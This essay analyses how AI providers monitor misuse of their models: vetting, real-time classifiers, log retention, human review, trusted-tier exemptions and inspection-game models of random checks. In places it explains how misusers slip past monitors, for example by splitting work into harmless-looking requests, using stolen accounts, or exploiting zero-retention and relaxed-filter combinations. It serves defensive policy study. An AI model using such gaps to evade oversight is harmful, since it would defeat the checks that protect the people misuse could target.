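# Exempting vetted users or checking at random: how AI providers should monitor use of their models

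## What do AI providers check, and what can a vetted user be excused from?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft sell access to large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and monitor how customers use them. Nearly all of that use is harmless, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biology. Monitoring lets providers find the customers behind such operations, but it also blocks some honest requests and can give the provider's staff access to confidential text. Providers therefore relax parts of it for customers they have vetted by checking such things as their identity, employer, stated purpose and account security.

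A trust tier is a class of users who get different access or different checking because of what the provider has verified about them. An exemption is release from a particular kind of check. Attackers can exploit exemptions by passing the vetting or by taking over the account of someone who has passed. The main alternative to exemptions is the random check, in which the provider picks what to review by chance, with a known probability, regardless of what the user has done. A provider can also combine the two. Airports and customs services have faced much the same choice with trusted travellers and traders.

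Three tests apply to that choice. Evasion risk is the chance that someone intent on misuse gets past the checks, including by learning who isn't checked. Cost covers reviewers' time, computing power, and what honest customers lose when their requests are blocked or their secrets exposed. Legitimacy is whether the provider can justify the arrangement to the people it checks, given that it will check some more than others.

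### The layers of checking

Vetting is the first check, and it happens before an account opens or enters a tier. It supplies context that the text of a request lacks. A security tester hired to break into a bank's network and a criminal trying to rob the bank may type the same words. According to Anthropic's guidance on the model Claude Fable 5, the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. But vetting happens at one moment, and it is often not thorough. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed four large vendors and found that all of them tie requests to an authenticated account, which falls short of the full "know your customer" checks that regulators demand of banks. This gap mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had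 no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The next check is the real-time classifier, an automated filter that scores a request or an answer as it happens and can block it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that some harm, such as data theft, can't be undone by the time anyone reads a log. Classifiers also now need little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage design at Anthropic in which a light classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final version replaces the light classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced, which adds almost no compute. That system flagged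 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the previous generation. A provider can therefore screen all traffic and has little need to sample. Saving compute is a much weaker reason to exempt vetted users than avoiding blocks on their legitimate work.

A classifier of this kind has no memory beyond the current conversation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants to get a remote job under a false identity. They ask for cover letters and help with interview questions, and each request is innocent by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. The most serious known cases are large. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) starts from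 an espionage campaign against thirty targets around the world, in which the attackers broke the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Log review does this. Software or people analyze stored prompts and answers later, and can link activity across sessions and accounts. Brown and colleagues measured how much the linking adds. Their system keeps the ordinary monitor, which gives each request a suspicion score. It then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts, and once a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests side by side. In simulated traffic with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while wrongly refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary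 monitor caught 55% at the same rate of wrongful refusals. The gain was moderate, and it was larger when harmless conversations made up a smaller share of the traffic. The system works in real time, so linking doesn't have to wait for a later audit, but it can only link a request to earlier ones that somebody has kept.

A second reason to store logs is that vetted customers' accounts can be stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen credentials of business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Because vetting only identifies who opened an account, a thief who uses it gets the same trust as the owner.

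Human review comes after automated checks. At Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, classifiers label harmful text, other software scores patterns of use, and a language model may then re-examine what these have flagged. An employee looks only when the automated review is inconclusive or unavailable. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar order, with automated detection first and staff reading some of the flagged content. Reviewers can confirm misuse and clear customers whom the software has wrongly flagged. They can also carry out slower investigations to work out what an actor was trying to do, who the actor is, and which other accounts belong to the same operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that does this full time.

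Providers have few investigators, and their cases take a long time. Anthropic took ten days to map the espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them. Its analysis of cyber misuse on its platform between March 2025 and March 2026 covered 832 banned accounts in total, which automated safeguards and investigators had found. A provider can run a classifier over every message but cannot assign an investigator to every customer, so the choice of whom to exempt and whom to check at random matters most for human investigations.

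### Four meanings of "exempt"

A provider that "exempts vetted users" could have dropped any of at least four checks: blocking, log retention, automated review and human review. Providers treat these separately. Microsoft, for instance, has customers apply for changes to its content filters, its abuse monitoring, or both.

When a user is exempt from blocking, the real-time classifier stops fewer of their requests, or none. Security testers and virologists need this exemption because their daily work resembles what the classifier is meant to prevent. It is also the most immediately dangerous exemption, since an impostor gets the harmful answer at once. But if the provider still keeps logs, it can discover the impostor afterwards, close the account and warn the victims.

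Exemption from log retention has the reverse effect, because the provider can still block requests but can't review them later. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this for reasons unrelated to misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, which governs its most capable models, keeps real-time classifiers running on all traffic, even for customers temporarily granted zero retention. The provider can still check each request, but it can no longer connect one request to another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. If a tip arrives a month later, the provider has no logs to read. Random checks of past use are also impossible unless the provider draws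 its sample while the traffic is passing through. A provider that grants zero retention to its vetted users may therefore have ruled out random review of their logs without having decided to.

A provider could instead keep the logs but excuse the user from automated review, so that no software searches the logs for patterns. The provider could still examine them later, but only an outside complaint or a random check would prompt it to. Few customers seem likely to ask for this exemption, since they usually object to strangers reading or keeping their material.

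The last kind of exemption is from human review. Software still reads the logs, but the provider's employees do not. OpenAI has such an arrangement, with encrypted logs that its staff may read only if the law requires it. The risk is in doubtful cases, where somebody has to decide whether an odd pattern is a crime or a training exercise. Microsoft warns that without human review its detection "may be less accurate". One remedy is to send the flag to the customer's own security team, as Anthropic plans to do for large businesses. This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch them, but it gives no protection if the customer itself is a front for the misuse.

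### Why most flags are false

All these layers produce false positives, which are flags on harmless use, and false negatives, which are misuse that goes unflagged. Tightening a filter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic openly accepted more false positives when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology questions and rerouting them to a weaker model. It reasoned that missing a case of misuse could be catastrophic, while blocking a student would only annoy them. An August update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), then cut the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85%.

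Even good automated layers can send human reviewers mostly false positives, because honest accounts far outnumber misusers. An imaginary provider, used as the running example from here on, has 100,000 accounts on a powerful model, half of them vetted. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. In a given month, 100 of the accounts misuse the model. The automated layers flag 90% of the misusers and 1% of the honest accounts, which gives 90 true flags and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900). About one in twelve of the 1,089 flags is correct.

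In general, if m is the share of accounts that misuse the model, r the share of misusers that the software flags, and f the share of honest accounts that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = m × r / (m × r + (1 − m) × f).

With m at 0.001, honest accounts far outnumber the others, so even if the software wrongly flagged just one honest account in a thousand, slightly more than half of its flags would be false. Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict harmful behaviour by AI models, guards against it by scoring every system at an assumed 8% rate of bad cases. At that rate, almost nine in ten flags from the detector in the example would be correct, only because misuse would be eighty times more common.

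Measurements on real detectors look no better than the invented ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined software that looks for AI agents taken over by an outsider, a different problem to which the same arithmetic applies. One detector with a respectable score on the usual accuracy measure gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of traffic. At 0.1%, about one alert in 250 was correct. Only one detector in the comparison, a simple one based on word frequencies, kept more than half its alerts correct at 2%, which shows that the problem is not inevitable.

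If vetting works fairly well, 90 of the 100 misusers in the running example might be in the unvetted half and 10 in the vetted half. Among unvetted accounts, the software raises 81 true flags and about 499 false ones, so reviewers find real misuse in one flag out of 7. Among vetted accounts, it raises 9 true flags and about 500 false ones, so they find it in one out of 57. The actual ratio for vetted accounts is probably worse, because vetted users include the people whose honest work looks suspicious. The detector of hijacked agents wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble attacks. If honest vetted accounts set off the software three times as often as other honest accounts, reviewers would go through 1,500 false flags to find those 9 misusers.

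This is the best practical case for exempting vetted users from human review, but its weakness is that it depends entirely on the figure of 10. A provider that stops reviewing the tier can no longer tell whether the figure is still 10, and a valuable exemption gives attackers a reason to push the figure up.

Reviewers' time limits how many accounts a provider can check. Pramod and colleagues treat that time as fixed. The provider decides how many false alarms it can handle and sets its monitor's threshold accordingly. Suppose the provider in the example has enough staff to review 1,000 accounts a month in depth. The 1,089 flags alone would use up that capacity, so every random check would leave a flagged account unreviewed. If the provider instead picked all 1,000 accounts at random, every account would face a check rate of 1% a month. If it picked them only from the unvetted half, the check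 rate would be 2% for unvetted accounts and zero for vetted ones.

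## What do AI providers excuse vetted users from today?

Providers exempt two groups of customers and vet them for different things. They block fewer requests from security professionals who show who they are and what work they do. Businesses with strict confidentiality duties can apply to have the provider stop keeping their prompts and answers, or stop letting its staff read them. A bank's security team, for example, might belong to both groups. Providers changed these terms almost monthly during 2026, so terms given below without a date are those of late 2026.

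### Fewer blocks for security work

In an early case in 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its biological-risk classifiers after vetting them manually. The larger programmes today are in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three tiers on 6 October 2026. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and there is no default limit on how many people in an organisation may use it. Red Team Access covers attacks that a system's owner has authorised, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. It allows up to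 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Members of all tiers also get Mythos, which the general public can't use. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. The programme loosens the filter only for cybersecurity, and the safeguards for biology stay in place.

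Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, the applicant then describes the security work, attests to some account-security measures and accepts the terms, so Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's own description to know the purpose.

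A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A small firm with neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

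These requirements would stop a casual impostor, but the provider learns much less from them about the individual employees who get access. The organisation applies once, and its administrator can add people later without a new application. In the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, and if the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access is looser, since on Anthropic's Team plan for small groups it applies to every user in the organisation.

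Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious aim. A filter probably couldn't enforce most of this list reliably, because it can't detect whether a tester has a contract.

Partly for this reason, members give up some privacy in return for fewer blocks. Data retention is required by default. Anthropic explains in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that retention lets it monitor for harmful cyber misuse within the programme and detect bad actors. By default, its staff also review what the automated systems flag. The company has moved some of its effort from prevention to detection, which suits an operation that takes weeks but is a poor defence against a single dangerous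 answer.

The exemption also covers only the organisation's own work. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval. For a managed service, the firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may not prompt it or see its raw output. Without these limits, one vetted firm could resell its exemption to any number of people Anthropic doesn't know about.

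OpenAI introduced a similar programme in stages. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, together with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Verification was meant to spare defenders the friction caused by restrictions aimed at attackers. Trusted users still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests.

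The programme later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of cybersecurity products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue let users work with the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails, which are filters outside the model that screen requests. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests.

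OpenAI also measured how often each combination carried out requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its standard form and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filter barely changed Sol's rate because the model still refused most of the requests. A provider can therefore relax the filter and the model's trained refusals separately. An impostor who got into Blue in August would have gained little help with this kind of work, but access to Red would have provided help with nearly all of it. However, the test used unusually aggressive requests, and Blue was meant for the more ordinary defensive work that filters block by mistake.

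Under OpenAI's current terms, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who applies as an individual still faces the standard safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval.

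After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and on the newer models the user then selects it for a request. This seems a good design because it limits the exemption to the requests that need it, while the usual filters still apply to the rest of a vetted user's traffic. It also marks the exempted requests, so a provider with few reviewers could concentrate on them.

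To get access, applicants must verify their identity or organisation and make legal attestations, and individuals also need a hardware security key. OpenAI once found a technical fault in its verification that was not linked to any known attack. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI continues to monitor approved users, and some filters can still block their requests, slow them down or send them to another model.

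Microsoft offers a similar exemption that is not limited to security work. Customers can ask Microsoft to modify the content filters, now called guardrails, on models it sells through its Azure cloud. They must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and meet further requirements. An account team gives Microsoft a good idea of who the customer is, but only weak evidence of what an individual employee will do.

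### The dispute over keeping logs

Until June 2026, eligible businesses could use Anthropic's models under zero data retention. Anthropic ended this exemption for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It began keeping prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nothing changed for older models, or for consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

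Anthropic combined the rule with limits on who could read the logs. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a way they can't suppress or alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except in rare cases where its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

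Many businesses still found this hard to accept. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including the largest US banks, and found that they generally understood the security argument but objected to an outside company holding the data. A firm that adds another supplier that holds its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some firms also work under rules about who may see particular material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and under those rules even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is an outsider. Few of the objections were to monitoring itself, since these companies have long monitored their own employees.

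In its competing offer on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep zero data retention available for its frontier models, while agreeing with Anthropic that some risks show up only across several interactions.

OpenAI's solution is called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. Even then, OpenAI's staff can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it, either to appeal or to help with an investigation. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the data itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. The rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide for businesses by the consultancy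 Convective.

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* presented it as an option for businesses that the June rule had put off. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access policies. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Companies can choose customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately.

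The article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* covers where a provider stores private data, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. The two new systems mainly change where the data is stored. Somebody still keeps the prompts and software still searches them, so "zero data retention" is a slightly misleading name for what OpenAI now offers with Private Safety Processing. This helps with detecting misuse, because the software can again link one session to another.

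Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so the company gave eligible customers a temporary exemption. They can use Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers, Usage Policy and enforcement systems to all of this traffic, and it can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. But it does not review these customers' logs, so it has gone without the protection that it introduced retention to provide.

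The temporary exemption was still running in November. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout that aims for broad availability in the autumn. The Cyber Verification Program's terms, in a version that covers models released on 9 November, still describe general availability as being in the future.

OpenAI also still offers its older opt-outs. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. With OpenAI's approval, business customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention, both of which leave prompts and answers out of those logs. Zero Data Retention also prevents some product features from storing conversations for the customer's own later use. Under either option, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

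### Who reads the flags

None of these providers offers to keep a customer's logs without searching them. Users avoid automated log review only as a by-product of zero retention, which leaves no logs to search. But customers ask directly for exemption from human review, and both new systems provide it.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the flags go to the customer's own staff, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now find people to work through the alerts. In the running example, automated systems send 1,089 flags a month to a provider that can review 1,000 accounts. About 509 of the flags concern vetted accounts. If customers handled those, the provider would have 580 flags to review and could use its other 420 reviews for random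 checks. It could no longer read the vetted half's logs, so it would make these checks only in the unvetted half, at a rate of 0.84% a month. The 9 flags on real misusers in the vetted half would go to the misusers' own organisations.

If such an organisation is itself behind the misuse, OpenAI's system works a little better, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of each flag and can use them to decide on enforcement. It could close a front company's account without reading its traffic. But it couldn't tell from the category and severity alone whether a genuine security firm was running an authorised exercise, so it would often have to ask the customer. Anthropic's announcement describes an alert to the customer and mentions no similar signal to Anthropic.

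Customers with an account team can also apply to Microsoft for changes to its abuse monitoring. The criteria for turning monitoring off are stricter for some advanced models. When Microsoft drops human review, it still notifies customers of suspected abuse, and it then has to rely on their answers instead of a reviewer's judgement. It tells customers to be ready to respond if they want to avoid an interruption of service.

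The law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI scans every customer's uploaded images for it and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even under zero data retention. This is the clearest existing example of a check that no amount of vetting removes, though a classifier selects the cases for review and they are not chosen at random.

OpenAI can also withdraw exemptions. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it can stop offering a particular customer zero retention on a model when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation and have people read it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, so a dishonest customer would know when to stop, and OpenAI would not have kept the earlier prompts.

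### Both exemptions at once

A customer can combine relaxed blocking with zero retention, which makes the provider rely much more on the original vetting. The Cyber Verification Program requires retention by default, but an organisation with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the programme's models under zero retention for internal work. The provider can then check the organisation's users only with the loosened real-time classifiers and whatever enforcement is possible without stored conversations.

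Amazon's Bedrock platform can't yet pass automated flags to human reviewers, which the programme normally requires. For now, Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. Oddly, these are the customers whose logs nobody at Anthropic would have read anyway. Anthropic has checked them twice, for the programme and for the exemption, and they may well be very safe, but it can't learn from either check what an approved account is currently doing.

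OpenAI has closed this gap for its specialised model. Customers with Daybreak approval must obtain zero data retention separately. Before using GPT-6 Cyber in a project that has it, they must set up Private Safety Processing, so that software can still compare one interaction with another. Anthropic plans something similar. Organisations in the programme will be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards once it is generally available. Until then, some of the customers with the most powerful tools can use the combination with the fewest checks.

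A random check would be one way to find out whether the vetting has worked, but the published terms of the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak don't mention one. Human review at Anthropic starts from an automated flag. The closest thing to a random check appears in OpenAI's documentation for its Decisions API, an interface through which developers use its models. Under the arrangement with encrypted logs that staff don't read, OpenAI says that flagged content and "a sample of requests may be retained for automated safety review". OpenAI doesn't give the sampling rate or explain how it selects the requests. It could use the sample to catch misuse that the classifiers missed, or only to measure how well they work. Providers may also review vetted accounts at random without announcing it.

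The table sorts the main arrangements by the four kinds of exemption. "Human review" means review by the provider's own staff.

| Arrangement | Who can get it | Blocking | Log retention | Automated review | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program (three tiers since October 2026) | Verified security professionals; higher tiers for organisations only | Reduced for cybersecurity | Required, unless the customer has a retention exemption | Continues | Covers automated flags by default |
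| Anthropic: temporary zero retention for Fable (since September 2026) | Eligible businesses, for internal use | Continues | None | Real-time only | No stored text to read |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (in phases from autumn 2026) | Eligible organisations | Continues | Customer can hold the logs | Continues across sessions | Not required; customer's staff handle flags |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue and Red (since August 2026) | Blue for individuals and organisations; Red for organisations | Reduced on some models | No exemption included | Continues | No exemption included |
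| OpenAI: Zero Data Retention | Approved business customers | Continues | None, except suspected child abuse images | Each interaction separately | Only suspected child abuse images |
| OpenAI: Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing (since September 2026) | Approved business customers | Continues | Customer holds the logs | Continues across interactions | Only text the customer shares, and suspected child abuse images |
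| Microsoft: modified guardrails and abuse monitoring | Customers with an account team or in an eligible programme | Can be reduced on application | Depends on the approval | Depends on the approval | Can be dropped on application |

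## How often must a provider check to deter misuse?

A provider that checked its vetted customers at random would have to choose how often to check. It couldn't check often enough to catch every misuser, but it may not need to, because a chance of detection well below certainty may deter someone with a lot to lose. Inspection games, which model an inspector with limited checks and a party who may break a rule, are a way to work out how often is enough. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace these models to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and describe later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

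### The basic game

The analysis starts with one provider and one user, who choose at the same time. The user either complies or misuses the model, and the provider either reviews the account or leaves it alone. Undetected misuse earns the user a gain, g. If the provider catches it, the user gains nothing and suffers a loss, L, such as a closed account, cancelled contracts or a prosecution. A review costs the provider c and detects misuse with probability d. Undetected misuse does harm, H, which the provider wants to avoid. The analysis assumes for now that detection always comes early enough to prevent the harm.

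Each cell below gives the provider's payoff and then the user's.

| | User complies | User misuses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider checks | −c, 0 | −c − (1 − d)H, (1 − d)g − dL |
| Provider doesn't check | 0, 0 | −H, g |

Neither always checking nor never checking is a stable policy. Suppose g is 1, L is 20, c is 1, H is 100 and d is 0.5. If the provider always checked, the user would lose 9.5 on average by misusing the model, so the user would comply. The provider could then save money by no longer checking. But if it never checked, the user would gain 1 from misuse, and the provider would want to start checking again.

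The game does have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, but both sides have to randomise. The provider checks just often enough that the user gains nothing on average from misuse, which means that (1 − pd)g − pdL = 0. The user misuses the model just often enough that a check is worth what it costs, c = qdH, where q is the probability of misuse. Solving these gives

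p = g / (d(g + L)) and q = c / (dH).

With the numbers above, the provider checks 9.5% of the time and the user misuses the model 2% of the time.

The penalty L affects only the check rate. Doubling it to 40 lowers the check rate from 9.5% to 4.9% and leaves misuse at 2%. A harsher penalty deters users at first, but then reviewers find less, the provider cuts back on reviews, and misuse returns to the level at which reviews are just worth their cost. Tsebelis made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), Rauhut uses the term "strategic incentive effect" to mean that each side's incentives change only what the other side does.

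The misuse rate depends on the provider's own payoffs, including what it gains or loses by catching misuse. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyzes ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. The equilibrium check rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who don't pay is the cost of a check divided by the fine. A larger fine reduces both. An AI provider instead loses revenue when it closes a large customer's account. If each closure cost the provider in the example 50, the equilibrium rate of misuse would double to 4%.

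Munich's check rate was roughly what the formula requires, and in equilibrium the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. The city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, in which case the checks weren't random for the people they most needed to deter.

### The deterrence condition

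A provider doesn't want to settle for 2% misuse. To deter this user completely, it has to make misuse a losing bet, so the overall chance of a catch, p times d, must satisfy

pd ≥ g / (g + L).

Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state deciding whether to violate an arms control treaty it has signed. The table shows this threshold for three kinds of user, again assuming that reviews recognise half of all misuse.

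| User | Gain g | Loss L | Chance of a catch needed | Check rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway account | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Vetted firm | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Vetted firm with a stronger model | 5 | 20 | 20% | 40% |

Someone caught misusing a throwaway account loses little more than the time it takes to open another. The provider would have to review every session to deter this person, and even that wouldn't be enough if reviews recognised slightly less than half of misuse. A vetted firm can be identified and has a contract and a reputation to lose, so reviewing fewer than one session in ten is enough. Nobody can measure g and L this precisely, but the difference between the rows is so large that rough estimates would still show that random checks deter best where the provider knows who its users are and they have a lot to lose.

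Vetting lowers the check rate needed to deter misuse, but not to zero, whereas the usual trusted tier treats vetting as a reason to stop checking. Vetting also often gives users something valuable, such as access to a stronger model. If that access raises the firm's gain from misuse to 5, the provider needs to check the firm about four times as often as before.

Deterrence also requires that the person who decides to misuse the model bears the loss if caught. A thief using a firm's account has the firm's access but loses only what he would lose with a throwaway account. If the gain g is 5 and the loss L is 1, the chance of catching him would have to be 83% to deter him, which no check rate can achieve when reviews miss half of all misuse.

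Deterrence depends on the product of p, the chance of a check, and d, the chance that a check detects misuse, so a provider can raise either. In cybersecurity tiers d may be low, because an authorised attack and a crime can look the same in the logs. If reviewers recognised only a quarter of misuse, the provider would need an 80% check rate to deter the vetted firm with the stronger model. Asking the customer for a contract or a test plan when something looks odd might deter more misuse than doubling the number of reviews.

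Wrong accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less attractive. Avenhaus includes them in a version of the treaty game. Suppose a review wrongly finds misuse in an honest account with probability a, and the firm then suffers the same loss as a guilty one. The required check rate is then g / (d(g + L) − aL). For the ordinary vetted firm, it rises from 9.5% to 11.8% if a is 10%. This increase is fairly small, though wrongly losing access could still seriously harm a firm.

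Arms control officials have often complained that this kind of analysis treats states that have ratified the treaty as potential cheats. A vetted customer could make the same complaint about random checks. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

### Repeated misuse, and harm before detection

Most serious misuse takes more than one session, so the chance of catching a misuser grows with each one. If a provider checks 5% of sessions and its reviews recognise half of the misuse they cover, it has a 2.5% chance of catching any single act. Its chance of catching at least one of 40 acts is 1 − 0.975^40, or about 64%.

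How much this deters depends on when the user gains from the misuse. If 40 sessions produce nothing until the last one, as with building a complicated piece of malware, a 64% chance of being caught deters anyone whose gain is less than about 1.75 times the loss from being caught. But if every session brings in money, the user can stop at any time and keep the earnings so far. Each session then carries only a 2.5% chance of being caught, so the loss would have to be 39 times what one session earns to deter the user.

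In the running example, the provider could check at most 1% of its accounts at random each month. If each review covers one month's logs and detects misuse half the time, the provider has a 0.5% chance of catching a given misuser each month, far below the 4.8% needed to deter the vetted firm. The cumulative chance first exceeds 4.8% after ten months, so random checks at this rate would deter the firm only from projects that last ten months or more.

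The figure of 64% also assumes that each review is an independent chance to recognise the misuse. The reviews may not be independent, because a person who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests can fool every reviewer in the same way. If half of all projects were recognisable in every session and the other half in none, the chance of catching the misuse over 40 acts would be only 44%. Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by reading an account's linked history instead of a single session.

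A provider that is likely to catch a misuser eventually may still do so too late. If each act has a 2.5% chance of being detected, about half of all misusers would get through 27 acts before the provider noticed, and 36% would complete all 40. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) quotes an international safeguards document whose aim is to deter "by the risk of early detection". In many of the models the paper covers, inspectors try to minimise the time between the start of a violation and its discovery.

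In one such model, Avenhaus assumes that a thorough inspection at the end of the year always detects a violation, while interim inspections sometimes miss one. If the penalty is larger than the gain from a whole year of undetected cheating, the state complies even without interim inspections. A late check can therefore deter as well as an early one if it is certain to happen. AI providers have no equivalent of this final inspection, partly because they often delete logs after 30 days.

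Early detection also limits the damage done by people who misuse the model anyway, but only where the harm builds up over time, as in a long-running fraud.

### Saving checks and announcing the odds

A provider with a fixed number of checks also has to decide when to use them. The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied this as a game over several periods, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the other side can count them as they happen. Once the inspector has used them all, the other side can break the rules without being caught.

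von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution. With n periods and m inspections left, the inspector should inspect now with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum, for i from 0 to m, of (n choose i) × b^(m − i), and b is the penalty for a caught violation divided by the gain from a successful one. He assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in the same period.

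A provider that can review an account only once should give every period except the last the same probability of review, and the last period 1 + b times that probability. Over four weeks, a throwaway account with b equal to 1 should be reviewed with probability 20% in each of the first three weeks and 40% in the last. For the vetted firm, with b equal to 20, the probabilities are about 4.2% in each of the first three weeks and 87.5% in the last. The provider usually saves the review for the last week because the firm is no longer deterred once the review has been used. The firm's expected gain from misuse is 0.125, compared with 0.6 for the throwaway account and 1 with no review.

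Unlike a site inspection, a log review is invisible to the customer. A provider can therefore check at a steady rate without customers learning when its reviewers are busy elsewhere, as long as the timing isn't predictable in some other way.

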